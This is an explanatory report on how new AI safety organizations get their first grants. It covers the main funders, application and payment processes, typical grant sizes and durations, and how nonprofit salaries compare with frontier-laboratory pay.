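# First grants to new AI safety organizations: size, duration and terms

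## Funders of new AI safety organizations and the parts of a grant

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, particularly from systems much more capable than today's. Some of the work happens in universities and in the companies that train the leading models. Small independent organizations, many only a few years old, do much of the rest. A new organization usually starts on a single grant, or sometimes a single investment. The size, length and conditions of that first grant (the first sum large enough to pay a founding team) largely determine whom the founders can hire and what research they can attempt.

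These organizations differ in what they produce. Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research study how models might deceive their developers and how to get useful work out of a model that nobody fully trusts. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour. Policy groups such as the Institute for Law & AI work on rules and advise the people who write them. Mission-driven companies try to sell products that make AI safer, such as testing tools or security products. Some register as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that the directors must consider.

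Few new AI safety organizations earn anything at the start, and the nonprofits may never earn much. A published method for catching a deceptive model is useful to every developer and to the public, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. An evaluator could charge the companies whose models it tests, but that would make it less independent. A company with a saleable idea still has to build the product before anyone buys it. *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for new safety organizations from staff at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, asks for "philanthropic founders", people who want to provide a social good that markets will not. Older organizations are mostly in the same position. FAR.AI, an established research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and the principal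 supporters it lists are grantmaking bodies of various kinds.

A nonprofit cannot measure its progress by rising revenue, as Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders points out, and even a company's revenue may not reflect the safety benefit its founders care about. So a funder has to judge a new organization largely on its people and its plan.

### Where first money comes from

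Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Its staff usually look for grantees themselves. Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, is a partial exception because would-be founders can put themselves forward for "pre-seed" money to explore an idea or "seed" money to launch an organization. Grantmakers have borrowed both terms from venture capital.

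The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 and distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its yearly rounds, a panel of part-time recommenders assesses the applications, and an algorithm called the S-Process combines their preferences into recommended grants. A round takes six to eight months. Founders who cannot wait that long can apply for Speculation Grants, which about 40 trusted individuals approve from their own budgets. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval, according to SFF. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round.

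The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the usual source of small first grants. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and also favours early, speculative projects. The new fund argues that reliable early money encourages people to found organizations, since most weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs. Some of the old fund's managers planned to continue making grants through Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026. Lightcone Commons also uses the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects, each donor chooses which evaluators to follow, and donors who favour the same project split the cost.

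In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a regrantor, usually someone who works in the field, who decides alone how to award it. Manifund, a platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, publishes the proposals and the regrantors' reasons. Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, raised $150,000 of bridge funding there, and Manifund lists all of it as coming from one regrantor, Joel Becker. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, now also makes seed grants to new projects.

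Incubators help people found organizations. Catalyze Impact matches co-founders, mentors them, and then presents the teams to donors through a "seed funding circle" for nonprofits or to investors through a separate network for companies. Halcyon Futures is an incubator, grantmaker and investor. It pays people to leave their current work, makes seed grants to nonprofits and buys stakes in companies. It reports 30 new organizations and companies launched so far.

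Governments pay mostly for research projects. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million with philanthropic and corporate backers. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university-led teams and so offers little to an independent start-up. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the AI industry's joint fund, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which reserves its remaining money for tightly defined research projects.

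Companies can also turn to investors who share the mission. The Safe AI Fund, which the *Founder Toolkit* lists as an early-stage venture fund, backs start-ups that build safety tools. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, donates and invests. An investor receives a claim on the company's future shares, often through a short contract known as a SAFE. Coefficient Giving has also begun to invest in some companies. By default it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that would be affected by the AI policy work it funds.

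A founder has less choice than this list suggests. The estimates for thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion of giving in 2026. Only six take general applications, and they account for roughly $142 million, or 8 percent. These figures are rough, and some money is counted twice because it passes from one funder to another. Coefficient's open calls make somewhat more money available to applicants, but the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work, and the Astralis Foundation, which expects to give around $100 million, takes no unsolicited requests. To get the largest sums, a founder mostly has to be someone the grantmakers already know or can easily find.

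The donors overlap as well. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, also supplies $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and both he and Tallinn back Lightcone Commons. The evaluators differ between funders, so a proposal that fails with one may succeed with another, but if either man changed his mind, several funders would be affected at once. New donors may reduce this dependence. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties a possible $40 billion a year to two stock market listings. Founders who need salaries this winter cannot include either source in their budgets.

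### One grant from application to renewal

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. In the first, a staff member called the grant investigator talks to a new organization's founders and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Founders who answered an open call can often skip this stage. In the second, the investigation, the founders explain what they want to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how they would use grants of different sizes. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the founders' time. Complex or multi-year commitments take four to six months.

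Coefficient has since sped up its approvals. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and staff approved $10 million for a mathematics institute under Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so founders without that standing should probably still expect the process to take months.

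Much of the discussion is about the budget, in which the founders list salaries, computing, travel and other costs. The monthly total is the organization's burn rate, and its cash divided by that rate is its runway, the number of months it can keep operating. Overheads that serve the whole organization, such as accounting, count as indirect expenses. Coefficient Giving usually limits these to 15 percent of direct costs, or 10 percent at universities, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. It also tells Tailwind applicants that it wants budgets with competitive salaries.

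If the investigator recommends the grant, senior staff often decide within a week or two. More than 99.5 percent of the grants they approve are eventually paid, but payment is not certain until a legal check is complete. Coefficient generally recommends the grant to a partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, which examines the recipient and sends the funds. For a US charity, the partner does little more than confirm its status in the tax authority's database. A foreign nonprofit commonly waits 45 to 90 days. The choice of partner can also matter to a young American charity because US tax rules require public charities to show broad public support. Money from Coefficient's accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation counts towards that test, while money from the Good Ventures Foundation does not.

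The founders then sign an agreement, which settles the amount, the duration, the permitted uses and the conditions of payment.

The amount is normally a fixed sum. SFF sometimes adds a matching pledge, a promise to pay a set amount for each dollar the organization raises from other donors, up to a limit.

A grant's duration runs from an effective date to a termination date. Coefficient's grantees cannot use the grant to cover spending from before the effective date, including costs that founders paid themselves while working unpaid. By the termination date, grantees must have spent the money or committed it by contract. They return the rest unless they get an extension, which they should request at least a month ahead. Some awards have no end date, and those grantees continue the same project until the money runs out.

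The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on a stated project or purpose. General operating support can be spent on any part of the organization's charitable work, including rent, a bookkeeper or a research direction the founders had not thought of when they applied. Some terms also cover the results of the work. By default, SFF requires grantees to release their intellectual property under open licences, with exceptions where publication would defeat the purpose, as it might for hardware designed to reveal tampering.

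A funder may send the whole grant at once or divide it into instalments, called tranches. A later tranche often depends on a milestone, which is a result or event that both parties agreed on in advance. Large foundations in other fields routinely include such terms. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions* for project grants make payment depend on the grantee's compliance and achievements, and require written approval before the grantee changes any budget category by more than 10 percent.

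In 2024, Coefficient Giving's median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and for individuals, and 40 days for nonprofits abroad. After payment, the grant investigator commonly gets in touch every six months, by phone or with a form, to ask about progress and problems. Most grantees write no formal reports. The law often requires them from foreign organizations and companies, but Coefficient Giving does not use them in its renewal decisions.

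Near the termination date, the investigator evaluates the organization again, paying more attention to what the founders have done since the last grant. The second investigation can be quicker, but the founders cannot count on that, so they have to start discussing renewal while they still have several months of cash. Tailwind grantees can apply for more funding before their grant ends, for example if an idea takes off after three months.

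SFF makes its main grants on a fixed calendar instead. Applications for its 2026 main round closed on April 22, the recommendations appeared on September 30, and SFF expected to pay before the end of the year. To be sure of a place in that round, a team needed a Speculation Grant by May 6. Without one, it could enter only if a recommender added its application directly, which rarely happens. In past rounds, more than 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated had a Speculation Grant, so most teams have some early money while they wait for the main decision, which took more than five months in 2026. Returning organizations must apply again, often to different recommenders, and an earlier award does not guarantee another.

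### Money for a team with no legal existence

Founders often need money before there is an organization to receive it. A funder can pay only a person or a registered body with a bank account in its own name. Two arrangements make funding possible before the new organization is registered.

The simpler option is to pay the founders as individuals. Coefficient's pre-seed money can go to people who have not yet set up anything, but for seed money they need a legal entity or a sponsor, or the ability to arrange one quickly. The entity does not need tax-exempt status yet, but without it there are usually more checks and a longer wait. However, *Closing the LTFF*, by one of the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers, reports that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy took up disproportionate time and exposed the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism,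 to disproportionate legal risk, and gives this as one of the reasons for stepping back. Lightcone Commons, which received part of the fund's remaining money, accepts individuals and companies, and its applicants do not need US charitable status.

A project without charitable status can be funded through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the money, usually for a fee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires independent researchers to have an agreement with a sponsor before applying, and nonprofits to be charities or be hosted by one. For example, its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $165,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, a research project, with Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity, so the grant legally belongs to Ashgro although the researchers do the work.

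Companies cannot use this route at SFF. They must incorporate and open a company bank account before they apply. SFF then decides case by case whether to invest or to make a "non-dilutive" grant, for which it takes no shares.

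## How much first grants pay and how long they last

Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, has published funding ranges for three stages. Pre-seed grants run from $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, and are usually structured as research or planning grants so that founders can develop an idea, build a team and find out whether the approach works. Seed grants pay for the launch and run from $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. "Scale" funding runs from $20 million to more than $200 million, with no set duration, and is for outstanding founding teams and existing organizations that want to expand.

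Pre-seed grants allow spending of $11,000 to $222,000 a month, and seed grants $56,000 to $1.1 million. These are the widest possible ranges. The lowest pre-seed figure is $200,000 spread over 18 months, and the highest is $2 million spent in nine. Founders with small plans will probably ask for short grants, and founders with large plans for long ones. In that case, the ranges narrow to roughly $22,000 to $111,000 a month for pre-seed grants and $111,000 to $556,000 for seed grants. A team at the top of the pre-seed range could then move to a small seed grant without having to spend faster.

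### Ranges from other funders

Coefficient Giving had already offered similar sums in a call for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026 and was open to both new and established groups. *Request for Proposals*, a short listing of that call, gives typical grants as $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A two-year grant at the top of that range would total $4 million, well inside Tailwind's seed band.

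The Astralis Foundation normally takes no unsolicited requests, but in autumn 2026 it invited proposals for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call it runs with Macroscopic on what countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada can do to make AI safer. Astralis expects to spend about $10 million and to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The budget would cover only about five grants of $2 million, so few applicants can expect the larger sums.

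Catalyze Impact, the incubator, works on a smaller scale. It says around $50,000 to $300,000 is enough to launch a new nonprofit. In each round, it shows three to six proposals to its seed funding circle, whose members can each give at least $15,000 a year.

| Source of money | Amount | Duration | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9–18 months | $11,000 to $222,000 |
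| Project Tailwind, seed | $2m to $20m | 18–36 months | $56,000 to $1.1m |
| Project Tailwind, scale | $20m to over $200m | Not set | – |
| Coefficient's AI governance call | $200,000 to $2m a year | 1–2 years | $17,000 to $167,000 |
| Astralis and Macroscopic call | Mostly $100,000 to $2m | Not set | – |
| Catalyze Impact's funding circle | About $50,000 to $300,000 | Not set | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed August 2026) | $5,000 to $200,000 | Not set | – |

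The Long-Term Future Fund's upper limit, as listed in Manifund's survey of funders, was the same as Tailwind's lower limit. The old fund made about 820 grants, many of them to individuals, averaging a little over $40,000. A request for $60,000 to test an idea for four months is still too small for Tailwind, so a founder has to look elsewhere, for example to Catalyze, BlueDot Impact or a Speculation Grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). BlueDot plans to give about $4 million in 2026, after giving $400,000 in its first months of grantmaking. A company can also apply to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which invests an initial $100,000.

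Funders use "pre-seed" to mean different things. In the same month as Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for "Launchpad Funds" in global health offered pre-seed money of $200,000 to $10 million over up to 24 months. The maximum is five times Tailwind's, but Launchpad recipients are funds, and Coefficient wants them eventually to attract and distribute $100 million or more from other donors. Some of their money will presumably go to other organizations, whereas a research group has to use all of its money itself.

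### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid in 2025

The best public record of what organizations receive, as opposed to the ranges funders publish, is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of awards from its 2025 round. The 88 awards total $34.33 million, with a median of $240,500 and a mean of about $390,000. Half of the awards are between about $101,000 and $565,000. Eight awards of more than $1 million account for a third of the money. The largest, $2,035,000, went to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

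Of the 88 awards, 49 fall inside Tailwind's pre-seed band. Another 38 are below $200,000, and only the AI Futures Project's is above $2 million. So the sum that Coefficient Giving now treats as the minimum for exploring an idea is close to what SFF typically recommended for an organization already at work. The comparison is rough because SFF's recipients include large established bodies such as the RAND Corporation, and many recipients have several funders, so an award may cover only part of a year's budget. Some recipients also do not work on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes 86 percent of the funding to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity.

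SFF's list has no founding dates, so it does not show directly what young organizations received. A rough substitute is to look at projects whose money goes to a host charity, since many new groups have no charitable status of their own. Excluding universities and the in-house teams of larger institutions, the list has 35 such awards. Their median is $230,000, close to the median for the whole list, which gives no sign that hosted projects received much less than the rest. This method can include older projects, such as AI Safety Camp, which has been running since 2018, and can miss new ones, such as the AI Futures Project, which receives its money under its own name.

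Of the 88 awards, 82 came with a Speculation Grant, and the median Speculation Grant was $40,000. A team with no other funding might plan on about that much until the main recommendation, which may be small. In seven cases the Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation, and the organization kept the larger sum. The Secure AI Project, for example, received a Speculation Grant of $520,000 and a recommendation of $383,000. Counting the larger sum for all seven raises the median award to about $254,500.

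The totals also include $9.71 million in matching pledges, 28 percent of the $34.33 million, which recipients could collect only by raising money from other donors. SFF's algorithm gave applicants a better score if they took some of their award in this form, because it counted the outside donations the pledge might attract. Applicants also chose the matching rate, and a lower rate meant they had to raise more to collect the same pledge. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a well-established research group, accepted up to $696,000 at 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it would have to raise about $2.8 million by the end of September 2026 to collect all of it. The Flourishing Future Foundation, with $270,000 at three dollars for each outside dollar, needed only $90,000. Two awards of the same stated size could therefore be worth very different amounts to founders planning a budget.

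### Typical sizes at different funders

Manifund's survey lists how much SFF and other funders gave in 2025 and how many grants each made, so their average grants can be compared. Manifund made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. SFF's average was nearly $400,000. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, averaged about $370,000 over 27 grants. Coefficient Giving's 226 public grants totaled about $400 million, or nearly $1.8 million each.

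These are averages over every kind of recipient, and Coefficient's includes large renewals, so none of them is the size of a typical first grant. But the differences are large enough to matter to a founder. Manifund's average, the Long-Term Future Fund's average and SFF's median Speculation Grant are all between about $25,000 and $45,000. That pays for a pilot, or for one person to do a specific piece of work. One such grant, which Habryka picked out as a good example, paid Daniel Filan $23,544 to make 12 more episodes of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. An SFF recommendation is typically several times larger than these grants. Tailwind's pre-seed range starts near SFF's median and goes up to about eight times that.

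The size of a first grant depends heavily on which funder is first to approve the plan, and the same plan might start with $40,000 or $1 million. The quality of the plan also affects the amount, as do the funder's usual grant size and the founders' existing contacts.

### Grants and requests of individual organizations

The next table lists ten sums that AI safety organizations received or requested, mostly near their start. The 2022 and 2023 entries are historical. The requests come from Catalyze Impact's introduction to the eleven organizations in its winter 2024–25 programme, where the founders said how much more money they could use and, in some cases, for how long.

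The two earliest grants went from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support* reproduces the funder's description of the first grant, and its *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* reproduces the description of the second.

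| Organization | Date | Granted or sought | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | March 2022 | Granted | $265,000 | Not stated | General support |
| Alignment Research Center | November 2022 | Granted | $1.25m | 2 years | General support |
| SERI MATS | By 2023 | Granted | $316,000 | 8 weeks | A training programme for new researchers |
| Lyra Research | Early 2025 | Sought | $100,000 | 6 months | Automating safety research with AI agents |
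| Aintelope | Early 2025 | Sought | $475,000 | 1 year | Simulating biologically inspired safety mechanisms |
| More Light | Early 2025 | Sought | $700,000 | First year | Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies |
| Wiser Human | Early 2025 | Sought | $400,000 | Not stated | Threat modelling and tests of AI safeguards |
| Live Theory | 2025 | Granted | $128,000 | Not stated | General support |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Granted | $2.035m | Not stated | General support |
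| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 2026 | Granted | $10m | Not stated | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |

Half of these grants and requests have no stated period. Without one, an amount is hard to interpret, because $400,000 could fund a small team for a year or a larger one for six months. Among those with a period, Lyra's request comes to about $17,000 a month, Aintelope's to $40,000 and More Light's to $58,000. All three are within the monthly range of a Tailwind pre-seed grant, but Lyra's request would be too small in total and too short for the call. SERI MATS spent its $316,000 in two months, but it was running a course for a group of trainees, so its rate is a poor guide to the cost of a research team.

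The founders in Catalyze's programme mostly wanted more than $300,000, the top of its funding circle's range. Nine of their requests included a figure, and the median was between $400,000 and $475,000, depending on whether one uses the bottom or the top of the ranges some founders gave. A typical team would have needed a second donor or a smaller plan. Several were already combining funders. Luthien, which wants to turn research on controlling untrusted AI into usable software, had a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which specializes in urgent gaps, and was still looking for $500,000.

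An award can fall short of a request, as Live Theory's did in 2025. The group, which is developing new methods for AI safety research, said early that year that it could use $100,000 to $500,000 to support about four full-time researchers and developers. Later that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $128,000. Of this, $70,000 was a matching pledge, which Live Theory could collect in full only by raising another $70,000 before the end of December. The total exceeded the group's $100,000 minimum, but the $58,000 without a matching condition was only a little over half of that minimum.

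At the high end, famous founders now start with sums far above the pre-seed range. Coefficient Giving's $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, which it calls an initial grant, is in the middle of Tailwind's seed range. Coefficient also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organization led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Both men had long research careers before they founded anything, which most applicants to an open call will not have.

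### What published figures leave out

Grant lists contain only successful applications, so SFF's median award of $240,500 does not tell a founder the chance of winning. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that funds projects in many fields through its own grants programme, is unusually open about its acceptance rate. It received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, or about 6 percent, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The organizers thought some of the rejected ideas were good, but they could not evaluate them in enough depth, had conflicts of interest or ran out of money. AI safety funders with more money per applicant may accept a larger share, so 6 percent is only an illustration.

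The size of an award also depends on the budget. After the 2025 round, SFF published a second set of recommendations for other donors, covering what its evaluators would have supported with more money than Tallinn had provided (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). So a small award may mean that evaluators had doubts about a project or that the money went further down the list than usual, and readers can't tell which from the published amount.

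Large totals often cover several years. Coefficient Giving announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is under $23 million a year. The Alignment Research Center's $1.25 million worked out to $625,000 a year. Press figures can also differ from the funder's. Stan describes Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant, while Coefficient reports recommending more than $70 million for it over two years. The smaller figure could be one grant among several or about one year's share of the total. Neither figure is a good guide to what Redwood received when it started.

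An organization may also appear several times in a grant list. SFF's list shows two awards to the Agent Foundations Field Network, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design, for a total of $244,000. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, has two awards for different teams and also receives money for projects it hosts. Databases also list repeat grants separately. Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone Infrastructure $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023, according to the grant list on Longterm Wiki, and SFF recommended another $1.3 million in 2025, all for general support. Counting every row as a first grant makes the typical figure too high where a row is a renewal and too low where one team has split its funding between rows.

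Public data leave out some grants. Manifund's figures for Coefficient Giving rest on the grants that Coefficient lists publicly, and Manifund could not establish how much Coefficient had given to AI safety outside that list. Publicity probably distorts the picture too, because funders write blog posts about $160 million grants and Fields medallists, while a $150,000 grant to two unknown researchers gets at most one line in a table. Founders who judge the market by announcements will expect too much money.

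### How quickly the money has grown

In 2022, $265,000 was a reasonable first grant from the largest funder in the field to a researcher as well known as Christiano. The same sum would now be near the bottom of Tailwind's pre-seed band. The $1.25 million grant that followed, which covered two years, would also count as pre-seed by size, but Tailwind would expect it to last at most 18 months. It came to $52,000 a month, slightly less than the lowest monthly rate for a seed grant today. The Alignment Research Center is only one case, and nobody has published a series of first grants to show the typical increase. The growth in the money available is much better documented.

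Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It made most of its grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and runs its own funds, directed over $60 million in 2025. Manifund expects about $350 million for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026.

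The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grew later and less evenly. It expected to distribute $21.29 million from its round in the second half of 2023, but that included $9.62 million of recommendations from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The 2024 total in SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) was $19.86 million. In 2025 the total was $34.92 million, including Speculation Grants above the recommended amounts. SFF planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million over the three tracks of its 2026 main round, but in September it recommended $63 million, including Moskovitz's $29 million. The remaining $34 million is close to the 2025 total, so the increase came from adding a donor. Lightcone Commons, which launched with a first round of about $20 million, aims to run a new round every three months and lets anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year take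 part.

It is unclear how much of this money reaches people starting something new. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch together account for almost $300 million of Coefficient's recent commitments, and two of the three are existing organizations with grants that run for several years. Coefficient says it encourages its grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries, so some of the new money goes into larger budgets for the same groups. Tailwind is its main effort to support new organizations. Coefficient also runs pitch days and offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders, but it has warned that it may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. Its funding is growing faster than the number of staff who can assess proposals, and Coefficient says staff time is now the main limit on its work.

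Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, forecasts about $40 billion a year in giving from AI wealth, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, Stan reports. The figure comes from a model and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so, according to KQED. However, the forecast covers all American giving, including to hospitals, universities and anything else the new donors care about. AI safety would receive an unknown part of it, and new donors usually take time to decide where to give.

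The growth could also reverse. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked a few people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are also heavily exposed to AI, which would mean that established donors could not easily make up for the missing new ones. Another respondent pointed out that safety money might matter less if AI had stalled. Organizations would still have salaries to pay, though, and a team with nine months of pre-seed money would need a renewal long before one with a three-year seed grant.

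## Salaries in first budgets and the pay of frontier laboratories

Salaries are usually the largest item in a new organization's budget. With $300,000, founders can hire one researcher for a year at the rates some Berkeley nonprofits pay, or two at the rates some remote nonprofits pay. The salaries they must offer depend partly on pay at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, because these laboratories recruit many of the same people.

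Job advertisements are the best public evidence on pay, but most employers that publish salary ranges have outgrown their first grant, so the ranges show the salaries a new team competes with and not necessarily what it pays. Advertisements also leave out founders' pay, because founders don't advertise their own jobs. American charities report their officers' pay in annual tax returns, but a new charity files its first return only after its first financial year ends.

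Live Theory's early request gives a rough idea of what small teams expect. Its upper figure came to about $125,000 a person, before subtracting other costs. The group did not say what period the money would cover, but if it was a year, each person would have earned much less than the best-known nonprofits now offer.

### What safety organizations offer

The highest nonprofit salaries are in the San Francisco Bay Area. Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organization, publishes a single salary for each level of seniority. Its advertisement for a Berkeley post, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists $236,000 at level 3, $346,000 at level 4, $451,000 at level 5, $670,000 at level 6 and $930,000 at level 7. Strong researchers who can run their own projects typically join at level 3 or 4. Resolution also pays 4 percent of salary into a pension.

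METR offers about the same. In December 2025 it advertised for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* in Berkeley at $250,000 to $450,000. In early 2026 it advertised another research post at the same salary and said it might pay very experienced researchers much more. Engineers can cost more than researchers. METR offers $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* with at least seven years' experience and the ability to keep untrusted AI agents contained. Operations staff cost less, though the available figure is from 2024, when METR offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a *Technical Recruiter*. That year METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, so the minimum for technical staff has since risen by more than a third and the maximum by only 7 percent.

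Remote posts usually pay less, and their employers are more varied. Timaeus, a small research nonprofit that studies how models develop during training, offered $70,000 to $140,000 to researchers and engineers who would start in April 2025. By January 2026 it was hiring contractors at $80,000 to $160,000, plus a premium of about 30 percent. FAR AI's *Research Scientist*, an undated advertisement, lists $80,000 to $175,000. AI Digest pays more, with $150,000 to $350,000 for a research scientist in a mid-2026 listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist/Engineer* lists $180,000 to $240,000, but the company is a consultancy that funds its safety team partly through its commercial work, so a nonprofit on its first grant can't easily match those salaries.

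The clearest London figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In spring 2026 it offered researchers and engineers £65,000 to £145,000, plus an employer pension contribution of 28.97 percent, according to a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Its researchers can also study frontier models before release, which few small nonprofits could arrange for their staff.

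### Laboratory pay in cash and shares

OpenAI offers alignment researchers in San Francisco a base salary of $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The work is close to what a safety nonprofit might do. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that studies how to train models to follow a user's intent and to report their own limitations honestly, and that publishes some of its results. METR's base salaries are almost the same as OpenAI's.

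Equity explains the gap between salaries at new AI safety organizations and pay at frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a frontier-laboratory researcher typically earns around $1 million a year in total, based on reported pay for mid-level OpenAI researchers. The most sought-after people earn more than $30 million, and academic postdocs earn around $50,000. Epoch AI calls these ballpark estimates.

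As a separate check, Anthropic's accounts show that its staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Share awards made up $1.1 billion of that (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). Across 5,300 employees, this is equivalent to roughly $450,000 a year each in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, plus $830,000 in shares. The total is about $1.28 million, almost two-thirds of it equity. This average covers all staff, not just researchers. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic was growing fast and the calculation uses the headcount at the end of the quarter.

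The table compares the midpoint of each employer's range with the midpoint of OpenAI's range ($347,500) and with Epoch AI's figure for total pay at laboratories ($1 million).

| Employer | Place | Midpoint of range | Laboratory cash as a multiple | Laboratory total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, research posts | Berkeley | $350,000 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Resolution, levels 3 and 4 | Berkeley | $291,000 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
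| AI Digest | Remote | $250,000 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| AE Studio | Remote | $210,000 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| FAR AI | Remote | $127,500 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| Timaeus | Remote | $120,000 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

Using Anthropic's average instead of Epoch AI's estimate raises the multiples in the last column to 3.7 for METR and 10.7 for Timaeus. All the multiples are approximate, because a salary range can cover both junior and senior jobs, and a remote researcher may live somewhere much cheaper than San Francisco. Even so, the best-funded nonprofits pay almost as much cash as the frontier laboratories, while the smaller remote ones pay little more than a third of what OpenAI does, excluding shares.

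In London even the cash gap is large. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) advertised a research residency for experienced technical people moving into AI safety, at £265,000 to £375,000 a year. The midpoint is three times the UK institute's, or about 2.4 times once the institute's pension contribution is included. Residencies last only six weeks to six months, so nobody earns the full annual sum, but a six-month resident at the bottom of the range would earn £132,500, not far below the institute's highest annual salary. Residents would not need a background in safety research.

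### What shares that can be sold change

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 18, 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion and its employees' holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The $232 billion is the offer price multiplied by the total of 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). It doesn't subtract tax or the price employees must pay to exercise their options. At least 400 early employees have $100 million or more, so a typical employee has less than the average.

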